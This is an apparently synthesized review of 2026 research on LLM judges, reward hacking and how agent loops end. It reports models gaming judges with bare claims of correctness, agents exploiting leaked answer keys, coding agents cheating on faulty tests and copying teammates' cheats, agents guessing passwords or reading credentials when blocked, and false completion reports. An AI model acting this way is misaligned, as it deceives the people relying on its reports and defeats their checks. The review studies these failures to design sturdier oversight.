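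In the second revision of a sample run, the author only changed some wording and added two sentences about how the experience had shaped the student's view of leadership, yet the judge's score for depth rose from 7 to 9. The author then returned the essay unchanged, and the judge's score for detail fell from 9 to 7.

Pan and colleagues also varied how much of the history each role could see. The judge's scores diverged from the human scores when the judge and the author both saw one earlier round, and diverged more when both saw three. When one role saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that a shared history leads both copies of the model to misread the criteria in the same way.

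The same model scored essays more accurately when it judged each one alone, without the history, and its scores stayed close to the human annotators' scores. A fresh judge is therefore an easy final check on a self-revised draft. However, this judge never guided the revisions, so the experiment doesn't show whether its scores would stay accurate if the author revised to raise them.

### Answers that assert their own correctness

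Training puts far more pressure on a judge than a few rounds of revision do, because each update makes highly rated answers more likely. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports the same divergence when Gemma-3-12B, a small open model, was trained on its own verdicts about GSM8K problems. In three of five runs, the share of answers the judge passed rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 24%.

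A judge from a different model family was also fooled. In the two affected runs it re-judged, it accepted about 35% of wrong answers before training and more than 60% afterwards. A checker that solved each problem without seeing the proposed answer was much harder to fool. When it supplied the reward, it passed only about 0.5% of wrong answers, although the model's accuracy didn't improve.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, had more success at first. They rewarded a model according to how strongly an evaluator answered "Yes" when asked whether a solution was correct. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as high as when they trained on the true answers. When they continued training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model's reasoning became formulaic, with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is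 that this is the correct answer".

Using several judges did not prevent the collapse. Rentschler and Roberts averaged the verdicts of four models, which made the reward smoother, but the model being trained still found wording that most of the judges accepted. Stopping early would have avoided the damage, but a developer could not have told from the reward when to stop and would have needed to track accuracy on problems with known answers.

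Giving the evaluator a small number of correct answers worked better than adding judges. Accuracy remained stable when the evaluator saw the correct answers for 10% of the training prompts, and it declined only slightly with 1%. The researchers suggest that these examples anchor the evaluator's judgments of correctness, but they did not test that explanation.

Judges of longer answers can make a similar mistake. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained models on science questions with a judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria. In one baseline, a model first imitated answers from a larger model that had seen the criteria, then trained on the judge's scores. The model increasingly claimed to meet the criteria without supplying the content. One answer to a physics problem received full marks for stating that it contained the required derivation, while another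 model's answer, which gave actual formulas, scored 0.648.

After 600 training steps, a search for such claims flagged 75.2% of the baseline's answers. Wang and colleagues had the same judge regrade the flagged answers under stricter instructions to ignore bare claims of correctness and quote text to support any credit for content. The baseline's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.422. An automatic check then removed credit where the quotation was missing or was only a heading or a request for an answer, which lowered the average to 0.404.

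The stricter instructions therefore accounted for most of the effect. Because they both banned credit for claims and required quotations, the experiment can't show how much the quotations contributed. Wang and colleagues also regraded the answers only after training, so they didn't test whether a model trained against the stricter judge would learn to exploit another weakness. The average score for their own training method fell only from 0.894 to 0.889, but just 1.7% of its answers were flagged, so the small drop is weak evidence about whether the stricter judge would underrate sound answers.

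### Agents that improve their own instructions

A system can also adapt to a judge without training, if one model rewrites another's instructions and the loop keeps the version the judge scores highest. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes months of running such loops for contract review, compliance checks and code-quality ratings.

In early runs, agents could read saved results from earlier evaluations, including the expected answers. They scored 100% on a set of 47 contract cases, but 68.1% when the saved results and their tools were removed. Across six sets of cases, every run with access to the answers scored 100%, while runs without access scored between 35.3% and 88.9%. No score threshold could have caught the problem, because the runs with access had the highest possible scores.

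Wahi discovered the leak because the agents had matched a faulty expected answer in one case that no honest analysis could produce. The system now deliberately includes impossible cases, so a perfect score triggers an audit. This can reveal a leak nobody anticipated, but it would miss an agent that cheated on only some cases.

Isolating the agents from the answer key did not protect the judge. In one loop, the optimizer, the model that rewrites the instructions, added the judge's preferred vocabulary to every explanation. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the agent became no better at finding defects. In another loop, the optimizer replaced a judge's scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge's replies became unreadable, so the program recorded a default score of 3 out of 5 each time. The default happened to be closer to the reference scores, so the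 average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop selected the broken version as an improvement.

Tuning a judge on a few examples can also exaggerate its accuracy. One code-quality judge gave the same score as human experts on 80% of the 15 code directories used for tuning, but matched the reference scores on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. Human experts had scored only 15 of the 54, and a model calibrated on those scores had labelled the rest. The lower figure therefore mostly reflects agreement with another model, so the drop doesn't reliably measure how far the judge had moved from human opinion.

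Wahi's current design puts several checks outside the optimizer's control. Fixed rules limit what an edit can change, and a reviewing model can't overrule them. The system then tests the edited instructions and restores the old ones if the pass rate falls. Over about 50 iterations, these checks blocked or reversed 13 changes. Six of those had passed both the fixed rules and the model's review but then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The optimizer also gets only three attempts to pass review, partly because each rejection gives it more information about what the reviewing model will accept.

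Held-out cases, which the optimizer never sees, also test whether a gain is real. On the largest set, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 training cases and 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases. This is consistent with a real improvement, but the held-out gain is only two cases. Most of the other held-out sets had only four to eight cases, enough to reveal a severe failure but not a modest one.

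### What happens after one cheat is accepted

When agents share their work, a false accept can affect more than one task. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming task with one faulty test, so a correct program could not pass every test. The instructions prohibited bypassing the tests and allowed agents to stop and report the problem. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it made the faulty test pass by forbidden means.

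When working alone, agents cheated 7% of the time. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Vaid traced most of the difference to one sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. 30 of 68 single agents cheated when given that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who weren't given it. Telling agents the stopping rule was therefore enough to encourage gaming.

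The table shows what happened when agents could see their teammates' work. The rows come from several experiments, all with gpt-5.6-luna, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| An accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |
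| An accepted cheat and a teammate's warning | 82% |
| An unlabelled cheat and the same warning | 20% |

The AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 agents cheated after seeing them. Other agents can still learn a working method from a rejected cheat. Vaid suggests removing rejected cheats from the shared record, but did not test this. Warnings worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat than afterwards.

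Cheating spread less to new tasks when the context was fresh. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first problem had an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the corresponding rates were 39% and 32%. The effect also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

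Repeated failure can lead agents to cheat even if they didn't at first. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) showed coding agents programs from a teammate that had learned to interfere with its tests. After seeing ten examples, GPT-5.5 cheated in 0.4% of first attempts. When its first attempt failed, it received error reports and tried again, and it cheated at least once in 24.9% of those tasks. Those tasks were probably harder than average, so the extra attempts may not explain the whole rise. Even so, testing only first attempts would miss most of this behaviour.

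Hu and colleagues also derive when cheating will spread through a chain of agents. Each agent sees *k* accepted programs from the one before. Let θ be the probability that it copies a cheat when exactly one of those programs contains one, and let *u* be its success rate when none does. While cheats are rare, each step multiplies their share of accepted programs by about

*R* = *k*θ/*u*

With five programs and a 10% chance of copying, *R* is 0.63 if agents succeed 80% of the time when they have no cheat to copy, so cheating dies out. If they succeed only 30% of the time, *R* is 1.67 and cheating spreads. A loop that keeps retrying very hard tasks is therefore more vulnerable to cheating, because it accepts little honest work to dilute the cheats.

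A check that the writer can't alter blocks interference with the tests. Hu and colleagues blocked all three kinds of interference they studied by running each submission in a separate process and comparing its outputs with the expected ones. Some models still passed by fitting their programs to the test cases. Preventing that requires final tests that the writer has never seen. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes such tests, but did not include them in the experiments.

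A separate reviewer also blocked most of the cheats, but the strictest reviewers rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers let more cheats through when Hu and colleagues showed them that a program had passed its tests. A loop that uses both tests and a reviewer should therefore withhold the test result until the reviewer has given its verdict.

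## Experiments on agents that decide when they are finished

In most agent software, the model that does the work also ends the loop. The program treats the task as finished when the model calls a completion tool, writes a set phrase or replies without calling another tool. Some commercial coding tools add a separate evaluator.

In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang and colleagues surveyed 17 widely used agent frameworks. In 13, a signal from the model normally ends the loop. In three, the surrounding program applies its own condition or cap. The documentation for the last one did not explain how a run normally ends. The researchers chose the frameworks to cover a range of designs, so the count doesn't show how common each design is in practice.

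The OpenAI and Claude agent toolkits stop at the first reply that contains no tool call. Hugging Face's smolagents stops when the agent calls a tool named final_answer, and CAMEL stops when the text "CAMEL_TASK_DONE" appears. A reply without a tool call is ambiguous, because it could also be a question or an admission that the agent is stuck. OpenHands, a system for coding agents, records any such reply as "finished", although it has a separate status for stuck agents.

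### Whether models can report their own progress

Wang and colleagues then tested whether models can tell how far a task has progressed. In their simulated telecom help desk, they told each model to end every message to the customer with one of four tags: gathering information, ready to act, partly done or completed. They worked out the correct tag from the state of the simulated systems.

Four of the 11 models that ran all the tasks nearly always left out the tag. The table shows the percentage of correct tags for four generations of OpenAI models that usually included it.

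| Model | Before acting | Partly done | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6 | 5.8 | 88.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4 | 11.5 | 87.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5 | 42.3 | 67.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6 | 100.0 | 48.1 |

The older models usually failed in the middle of a task, and most of their wrong tags named a stage they had already passed. GPT-6 Astra made no mistakes in the middle of tasks but often failed to report completion. Except in tasks that ended in a transfer to a person, it never used the "completed" tag before the customer indicated that the problem was solved. That may be sensible caution, but a loop that relied on the tag would have kept finished tasks open.

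The figures for the last two models include tags inside replies that the models had wrapped in JSON, a data format. This wrapping caused the researchers' strict parser to reject all of GPT-6 Astra's tags, which shows that a program can miss a correct signal because of its format.

Models can also report completion when work remains. In scripted conversations, Wang and colleagues withdrew a tool needed for the unfinished step and assigned that step to another system. False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models. The models may have taken "completed" to mean that their own part was done. The researchers made both changes together, so the result doesn't show which one mattered more.

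The choice of stop signal also affected how many tasks the agents finished. In live runs of 12 scenarios, the completion rate was 13.0 percentage points lower for a design that required progress tags than for one that stopped at a reply without a tool call. Of the runs with tags, 22.7% ended because the tag was missing, and only 1.6% ended on a false claim of completion. With the other design, 45.5% of runs stalled because the agent wrote to the user when it should have acted.

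### Coding agents that need outside help

An agent may also face a task that it can't complete alone. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen and colleagues introduce ImpasseBench, a benchmark for this. They took 102 solvable repair tasks from ten Python projects and added twelve kinds of blocker, one at a time.

| Effect of the blocker | Conditions | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Stops the repair | Read-only file system; no space to write; unreadable source code; write-protected source code; missing software package; working environment lost early | Check for a permitted way to recover, then ask for help |
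| Stops the testing | Unreadable tests; damaged Python installation; working environment lost after an edit | Save the repair and report that it is unverified |
| Clears on its own | One failed call to the version-control program; two failed calls to the working environment | Try again |
| Leaves nothing to repair | Bug already absent | Report this and leave the code unchanged |

Chen and colleagues mark the step at which the evidence becomes sufficient, which depends on the blocker. For a missing package, the agent must have encountered an import error and tried and failed to install or download the package. For a lost working environment, it must have encountered three connection errors in a row, because the temporary version of the fault clears after two. These rules set a reference point for scoring, but meeting them doesn't prove that every possible repair has failed.

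Eight models produced 19,371 runs of up to 80 steps each. They attempted each combination of task and condition twice, once with a tool for asking a person for help and once without. Even without that tool, they could end a run honestly by marking the result as unverified.

In 4,344 runs without the tool, the agents needed outside help. They gathered enough evidence in 98.6% of these runs, usually within the first ten steps, yet 33.5% used up the whole budget. The budget was ample, since 98.5% of runs with no fault or a temporary one finished within it. The agents had found the problem but made an average of 38.9 more tool calls after the marked step.

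A test for repeated actions would have caught only some of this behavior. When the working environment disappeared early, 79.3% of Kimi K2.5's later calls exactly repeated an earlier one, compared with 5.9% of Claude Haiku 4.5's, although Haiku made 74 further calls on average. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists unjustified repetition as a separate failure from continuing after a task is complete. Haiku's runs show a further case, in which an agent keeps issuing new commands that cannot restore the environment.

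Agents that kept going sometimes also acted unsafely. In 3.8% of the runs that needed help, agents tried to guess passwords, read protected credentials or interfere with the tests. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 18.0% of its runs. Every run with such behavior included at least one unsafe request after the marked step, which stopping at that step would have prevented.

### Adding a way to ask for help

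The escalation tool ends a run with a ticket for a person. Among the 4,271 pairs of runs in which the agent had enough evidence both times, the share of runs that exhausted their budget fell from 34.0% without the tool to 6.7% with it. The average number of later calls fell from 38.9 to 17.5, and the share of runs with an unsafe request after the marked step fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. The agents also received an instruction to hand over lasting problems with their environment, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the tool from that of the instruction.

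The table covers all the runs that needed outside help. Its last column gives the share of tickets that a model judge considered sufficient for a person to act on. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Stopped by a limit, no tool | Stopped by a limit, with tool | Runs with a ticket | Sufficient tickets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4 | 25.8 | 68.9 | 59.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.1 | 13.8 | 82.0 | 52.7 |
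| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 48.8 | 12.2 | 82.0 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5 | 0.5 | 93.7 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 49.4 | 72.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 0.6 | 0.0 | 19.7 | 86.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0 | 0.0 | 90.8 | 87.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 93.7 | 92.1 |

The tool helped most for models that had been running out of steps. The GPT-5.6 models already stopped by themselves, but they stopped sooner with the tool. The smaller Qwen model rarely used the tool and usually ended by marking its work as unverified.

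The tool also caused some premature handoffs. In ten runs, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent asked for help and submitted no repair even though the environment would have recovered after two failed calls. Terra's success rate on temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%, a net loss of 13 repairs. Premature handoffs can account for at most nine of those 13.

The escalation tool helped little in cases where agents should have ended the run differently. When the bug was already absent, agents reported this and left the code unchanged in 10.7% of runs without the tool and 11.5% with it. When agents couldn't read the tests, they said their work was unverified in 12.1% of runs without the tool, and the share of acceptable endings rose only to 14.8% with it.

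For the smaller Qwen model, Chen and colleagues added a monitor outside the agent that tracked error messages and recovery attempts. When these matched a known pattern, the monitor reminded the model to review what work was still possible. It also provided a partly completed ticket, but the model still made the decision.

On 102 new tasks with lasting blockers, the monitor raised the share of runs with an accepted request for help from 16.3% to 42.5%. A script then removed the blocker and let the agent continue, and the share of successful repairs rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. Success on tasks without blockers barely changed. The researchers tested the monitor on only this model.

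The judge rated 74.1% of the 3,149 tickets as sufficient and the rest as partly sufficient. Nearly all of them fully described the blocker, the help needed and the condition for resuming work, but 35.7% left out part of what the agent had already changed or tested. The form had no separate field for this information, so adding one is an obvious first remedy. The judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, also received the highest score. It was not told which model had written each ticket, but it may still have favoured its own style.

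### Claims of success and failure in robot tasks

An agent overclaims when it reports success after failing, and underclaims when it reports failure after succeeding. Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured both in *CodeActionBench*, where models wrote code to control a simulated two-armed robot in 25 tasks, such as stacking objects or passing them from one arm to the other. To end an attempt, the agent called a tool and stated whether it had succeeded. A hidden program checked the outcome, but the agent never saw the result.

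The table counts the outcomes for three combinations of model and control software, each with 75 attempts.

| Outcome and report | GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | Claude Opus 5, researchers' software | Claude Opus 5, Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded, reported success | 54 | 36 | 30 |
| Succeeded, reported failure | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Succeeded, no report | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Failed, reported failure | 14 | 14 | 12 |
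| Failed, reported success | 3 | 13 | 11 |
| Failed, no report | 3 | 11 | 18 |

Underclaims were rare, but overclaims were common enough to matter to anyone who relies on the agent's reports. About 5% of GPT-6 Astra's success claims were wrong (3 of 57), compared with about 27% of Claude Opus 5's with either control program. GPT-6 Astra reported success more readily here than in the telecom tasks, so a model's accuracy about completion in one setting is a poor guide to its accuracy in another.

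All the missing reports in the table came from attempts that reached a limit on tool calls or elapsed time. The limit stopped the agent before it gave a verdict, so a missing report is neither a correct judgement nor a mistake. Including these attempts in the failure count can distort comparisons. Opus overclaimed in 26.8% of all failures in Claude Code and 34.2% in the researchers' software. Among failures that ended with a report, the rate was 48% in both.

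Leaving out the silent attempts can still bias the overclaim rate, because agents that run out of time may differ from those that finish. If all 18 silent failures in Claude Code had ended with a claim of success, the overclaim rate there would have been 70.7%. Claude Sonnet 5 gave no verdict in 70 of its 75 attempts, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about its judgement. An evaluator could learn more by asking for a verdict just before the time limit.

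### Taking the decision away from the worker

Another solution is to ignore the worker's claim that it is finished. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) defines a loop with three parts: a worker, a check and a budget. The check reads the work but not the worker's account of it, and the worker can't change the check's code or reference data. The loop reports "done" only after the check passes. The paper contrasts this with an agent system that DeepSeek released in August 2026, whose documentation describes completion as "worker self-declaration".

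The design also distinguishes bad work from a broken check. If the worker produces a file that the check can't read, the check rejects it and the worker tries again. If the unreadable file is the check's own reference data, another attempt can't help, so the loop stops with an error. The program identifies which case applies from a list of protected files that the developer provides before the run.

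Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that such a loop always ends, and they give the largest possible number of attempts in advance. A single loop with a cap of *m* attempts makes at most *m*. In a larger project, a failed task can send work back to an earlier one, which restores the attempt budgets of the tasks that run again. If task *v* has a cap of *m*ᵥ and the project allows *R* such repair rounds, then

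total attempts ≤ (*R* + 1) × Σ*m*ᵥ

With three tasks capped at 4, 3 and 5 attempts and two repair rounds, the project can make at most 3 × 12 = 36 attempts. The repair limit must cover the whole project and must never reset, or repairs could continue forever. The proof also assumes that each call to the worker or the check ends and that no task is waiting for a person's approval.

A cap on attempts doesn't limit the length of each one, so the system also enforces a budget while the worker is running and reserves part of it for a written handoff. With a 60-minute budget and a five-minute reserve, the worker would have to stop work after 55 minutes and use the rest to report its progress. A check that has already started may run over the budget, because cutting it short would leave no verdict.

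A second theorem guarantees that if a project is reported as "done", its log contains a passing verdict from the check for every task, and no worker's claim affected the decision. In one test, the researchers had misconfigured a coding agent, so it saved its file outside the project folder, but it still reported "Created and verified". The check found no change in the project, so the loop rejected every attempt and stopped at its cap of four, whereas a loop that relied on the agent's report would have accepted the first attempt.

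The theorem proves only that the work passed a check, so the work may still be wrong. In their own catalogue of loops, Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 faulty checks that had already passed review. One tested whether a set of accounts balanced and whether every transaction had a category. An empty set of accounts meets both conditions, so a worker could pass by deleting everything.

After the researchers repaired the checks, none of 209 deliberately damaged pieces of work passed. But they had used the same kinds of damage to find the faults, so this result mainly showed that those tests could reveal no more faults. They then left the checks unchanged and tried a new kind of damage, which kept the structure of a document or program but removed its content. The checks accepted 14 of 60 cases, or 23.3%. One check passed a data-processing agreement that had all the required headings but no text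 beneath them.

That rate applies to artificial damage, and a real worker may make different mistakes. A team therefore needs to measure false accepts on errors like those its own agents make, including errors that the check's designers did not anticipate. False accepts also build up over repeated attempts. If each attempt has an independent 23.3% chance of a false accept, a worker that never gets the task right will pass within four attempts 65% of the time. A check in separate code can also miss the same errors as the worker if the same model produced both the check and the work.

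Some requirements are hard to express as a fixed check, so Bhardwaj and colleagues allow a model to judge the work too, but only if the work must pass both the model and the fixed check. They prove that adding the model can't increase the share of wrong drafts that pass, although it may reject more correct ones. The proof covers a fixed set of drafts, whereas in a loop, rejecting a correct draft leads to another attempt, which could be wrong and still pass both checks.

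## Records of loops in everyday use

Developers already leave coding agents to work alone for hours. Evidence about how these agents' loops end comes from product documentation, logs of developers' sessions and accounts of single projects. These records cover real work, but they rarely include a hidden test of whether the finished work was right.

### How Claude Code and Codex end a goal

Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, both have a /goal command. The user types a condition, and the agent works towards it turn after turn without further prompts. The products differ in who decides that the work is done.

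According to Anthropic's documentation, a small, fast model in Claude Code reads the goal's condition and the conversation after each turn, then returns one of three verdicts with a short reason. "Not yet met" starts another turn, with the reason as guidance. "Met" ends the goal as a success, and "impossible" ends it as a failure. The evaluator can't run commands or open files, so it can use only what appears in the conversation. The loop also stops if the agent answers the evaluator for several turns in a row without using a tool.

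Users can limit a run by adding a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns" to the condition. The evaluator model also judges that clause by reading the conversation, so the program itself does not enforce the limit. Resuming a saved session resets the turn count, but the proof in *Bounded Loops* that a project must end requires a repair limit that never resets.

Claude Code now retries up to three times after a temporary failure, such as a dropped connection, and then pauses. If a background task has delayed evaluation for 30 minutes, the program prompts the agent to check whether the task is stuck. Anthropic at first set no limit on these check-ins in idle sessions, then capped them at three between the user's messages.

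In Codex, the working agent decides when to stop. According to OpenAI's *Follow a goal*, it stops when it is "confident it has reached the stopping condition". OpenAI's *Prompting* says the goal text is both the starting prompt and the completion criteria. When the `/goal` command appeared, Willison (2026) noted in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* that the loop can also end when a token budget runs out.

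According to a copy of the agent's instructions on CSDN, a Chinese site for programmers, the agent may mark a goal "complete" only when no required work remains, and "blocked" only when the same obstacle has recurred in at least three consecutive turns. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists no change between late October and 18 November 2026 to how goals end.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
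|---|---|---|
| Who decides that the goal is met | A separate model | The working agent |
| Evidence available | The conversation | The conversation, files and commands |
| Response to a lasting obstacle | "Impossible", if the evaluator judges it so | "Blocked", after three turns with the same obstacle |
| Optional limit | A turn or time clause in the condition | A token budget |

Claude Code's evaluator did not write the work it judges, but it relies on the worker to report evidence honestly in the conversation. Codex can rerun a test before deciding whether to stop, but the model that made a mistake also judges whether it has been fixed. Claude Code users can have tests run independently of the worker by writing a Stop hook, a script that runs after every turn. The documentation describes how these products should stop but gives no error rates, so it doesn't show how often they stop at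 the right time.

### A good condition and a bad one

Anthropic advises users to name a measurable end state, a way to prove it has been reached and anything that must not change. Suppose a developer combines Anthropic's examples into one condition: the loop stops when all tests in the folder test/auth pass, the command "npm test" exits with code 0 and no other test file has changed, or after 20 turns. A run might go like this.

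| Turn | What the conversation shows | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent edits the login code and reports the bug fixed | Not yet met | No test result |
| 2 | Two tests fail | Not yet met | Two failures remain |
| 3 | "npm test" exits with code 0 | Not yet met | No list of changed files |
| 4 | The list of changed files contains only login code | Met | Every clause has evidence |

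The agent's claim in turn 1 has no effect because the condition requires a test result. But the condition protects only test files outside test/auth, so the agent could delete a failing test in that directory and still satisfy every clause. Forbidding changes to any test file would prevent this.

One poor condition, from Osmani's *Practical Loop Engineering* (2026), is to keep going until a design "is good". Suppose the agent rewrites the page's style sheet and describes the result as clean and modern. The evaluator can't open the page. If it accepts the description, the agent has in effect approved its own design. If it objects to something, such as weak contrast, the agent changes the colours and describes them as better, and the evaluator still can't check. The condition sets no turn limit, and the halt for inactivity doesn't apply while the agent keeps editing files.

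Osmani's example of a sound goal requires a score of at least 92 from Lighthouse, a tool that measures web page performance, and a main loading time under 1.8 seconds. The agent must not change certain interfaces, and it must abort after two turns without improvement and stop after at most ten turns. The goal combines an outside check, a test for lack of progress and a limit on turns. But if the score varies between measurements, repeated checking can still produce a lucky pass.

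Vague goals have caused trouble in Codex too. *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes using Codex to search open-source software for bugs in a joint project with OpenAI. One of the company's worst goals was just to find bugs in a named program. Codex could not tell when it had finished, so it kept running and reported bugs with no practical effect. A goal could also be too narrow. Codex found no variants of a known bug when the engineers gave it the exact cause, but it found many when they described the type of bug in one sentence, and they reported nine.

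Codex also tended to skip parts of the code even when the engineers told it to read everything. They built a tool that records which lines Codex has read, so they could check its coverage without relying on its own account. When the goal included a coverage target, Codex pursued coverage and neglected the search for bugs. Instead, the engineers had Codex pick the five most promising areas, gave each its own session, and added one session to search freely.

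Trail of Bits treats "no bugs found" as an intermediate result and tells the agent to continue. This guards against stopping too early, but if the code has no bugs, the agent can't meet its goal honestly. The goal therefore encourages false findings, which makes the later checks important. In the company's search of the Rust compiler, two different models had to accept each finding, and a person then checked it before submission. The company reports the bugs that passed these checks but not how many findings were rejected, so readers can't tell how often the loop stopped on a false one.

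### Anthropic's loops with a separate evaluator

In March 2026, Anthropic published an engineer's account of loops in which one agent builds and another evaluates. The engineer found that agents confidently praise their own work even when it is mediocre, and that making a separate evaluator strict was easier than making the builder critical of its own work.

One of these loops designed web pages. The evaluator used each page in a browser, scored it for design quality, originality, craft and functionality, and wrote a critique. The builder then either refined the design or started a new one. Runs took 5 to 15 rounds and up to four hours. Scores generally rose before levelling off, but the engineer regularly preferred a version from the middle of a run to the last one. The pages also tended to become more complex, as the programs did in the experiment by Shukla and colleagues.

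Stopping early could also mean missing a good design. In a run that designed a site for a Dutch art museum, round 9 produced a polished but conventional page. In round 10, the builder abandoned it for a three-dimensional gallery with doorways between the rooms, a bolder idea than the engineer had seen from a single attempt. No convergence test could have predicted that change from the earlier drafts. Saving every version and letting a person choose would suit both kinds of run, since the choice of the best page is a matter of taste.

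Part of the improvement came from the instructions, not the loop. The builder's prompt included the scoring criteria, and even its first drafts were noticeably better than pages made without the criteria. Huang and colleagues had found the same effect when they improved the first prompt in a self-revision experiment.

The engineer then adapted the method to build whole applications with Claude Opus 4.5. Before each stage, the builder proposed what it would make and how to verify it, then negotiated with the evaluator until they agreed on what counted as done. For one stage of a program for making video games, they agreed on 27 criteria. The evaluator tested the running program and graded it on several qualities. A grade below the threshold for any one quality failed the stage, so an attractive interface could not make up for a broken function. Agreeing beforehand also keeps the builder from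 redefining success to fit what it has made. But the builder drafts the tests, so a lenient evaluator could agree to an easy standard.

Even with hard thresholds, the evaluator was lenient in early runs. It identified real faults, then argued that they were unimportant and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed less obvious bugs. The engineer read its logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions, repeating this several times before the grading was reasonable. The evaluator's standard therefore came from a person's judgement, and the evaluator still missed some bugs.

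The full system cost more than 20 times as much as a single agent on the game-making program. The engineer could play the full system's game, but the single agent's game did not respond to the controls. This was one comparison on one request. The full system also had a planning agent that wrote a much larger specification, so the result doesn't show how much the evaluator contributed.

When Claude Opus 4.6 became available, the engineer removed the stages and moved the evaluation to the end of the build. The system built a music program in a four-hour run that cost $124. The evaluator found in its first review that users could not drag clips along the timeline, and in its next that the record button captured no sound. The engineer found the evaluator unnecessary for simpler tasks and concluded that it is worth its cost only when a task exceeds what the model can do reliably alone. The two-rate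 model supports this view.

### Premature claims in developers' sessions

Session logs cover far more projects than one engineer can describe. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories. They used a language model to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work, then ran a second pass to remove episodes that the conversation did not support. Human reviewers checked 200 of the 16,118 remaining episodes and judged 93% of those 200 genuine.

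In 22.58% of the episodes (about 3,600), the agent misreported its own work by claiming success, completion or readiness too soon. Some agents said that tests or deployments had succeeded, but the next turn showed that they had not. In over a quarter of these cases, the agent also broke an explicit instruction, for example by reporting that it had met a requirement when the required file was missing.

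The 22.58% is a share of visible disputes, not of all completion claims. The study doesn't count claims that were true, and it can't detect false ones that nobody noticed or that a developer fixed without comment. It therefore shows that premature claims are a common source of friction, but not how likely a particular report of "done" is to be false.

From February 2025 to April 2026, misreporting grew as a share of all episodes, but the number of episodes per user message fell, so false claims did not necessarily become more frequent. The increase in share is also less certain than it looks in the overall figures, because it was not statistically significant in either code editors or command-line tools when Tang and colleagues analysed them separately. Misreporting made up more of the episodes in command-line tools, and those tools supplied more of the later sessions, so the changing mix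 of tools may explain part of the rise.

Only 1,504 episodes had a visible resolution. In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, and in 2.99% it corrected itself. The method undercounts self-correction, because an agent that fixed a mistake before anyone complained would not normally enter the sample. Even so, these developers caught many problems before the problems caused damage, and 90.50% of the episodes led only to wasted effort and lost trust. In an unattended loop, nobody is there to object, and the loop may end because the agent falsely claims to have finished.

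### Why one clean review is weak evidence

Some loops continue until a reviewer finds nothing more to fix. Calboreanu (2026), in *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems*, used this rule to audit the instructions for a working system of seven agents, which filled eight files and about 7,150 lines. In each round, Claude agents looked for inconsistencies, and Calboreanu had the defects fixed before the next round. The agents found 15, 8, 12, 2, 8, 1, 4 and 1 defects in the first eight rounds, and the audit ended after the ninth, when they found none.

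The auditor found one of the most serious defects in the round just before the clean pass. One agent's instructions used the field name "priority_score", while the next agent's used "fix_priority", which could have made the system fail without an error message. Earlier, in round 6, the auditor found only one defect. If the auditor had missed it, the loop would have stopped with up to six defects still in place.

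A follow-up test shows how easily that can happen. Calboreanu planted five defects in a much smaller set of instructions and had models from four companies audit it three times each. In two of its three audits, Claude found a mismatch between two files. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a system contains one such defect, and that each audit independently has a two-thirds chance of finding it if it is there. After one clean audit, the chance that the defect is present is still 25%. After two, it is 10%.

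Calboreanu recommends requiring two clean passes in a row, but repetition helps only if the auditor sometimes finds the defect. xAI's Grok missed another of the planted defects in all three of its audits, so more passes by Grok might never have found it. All the other models found that defect every time. Using a different model for the second pass would therefore catch some defects that the first model would keep missing.

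The nine counts don't measure how quickly such audits converge, because the method changed between rounds. In the first two rounds, each auditor read one file at a time and could not compare files. Auditors did not read all eight files together until round 6. The later increases may come from this wider search, from faults introduced by earlier fixes, or from both.

### Approval at first reading

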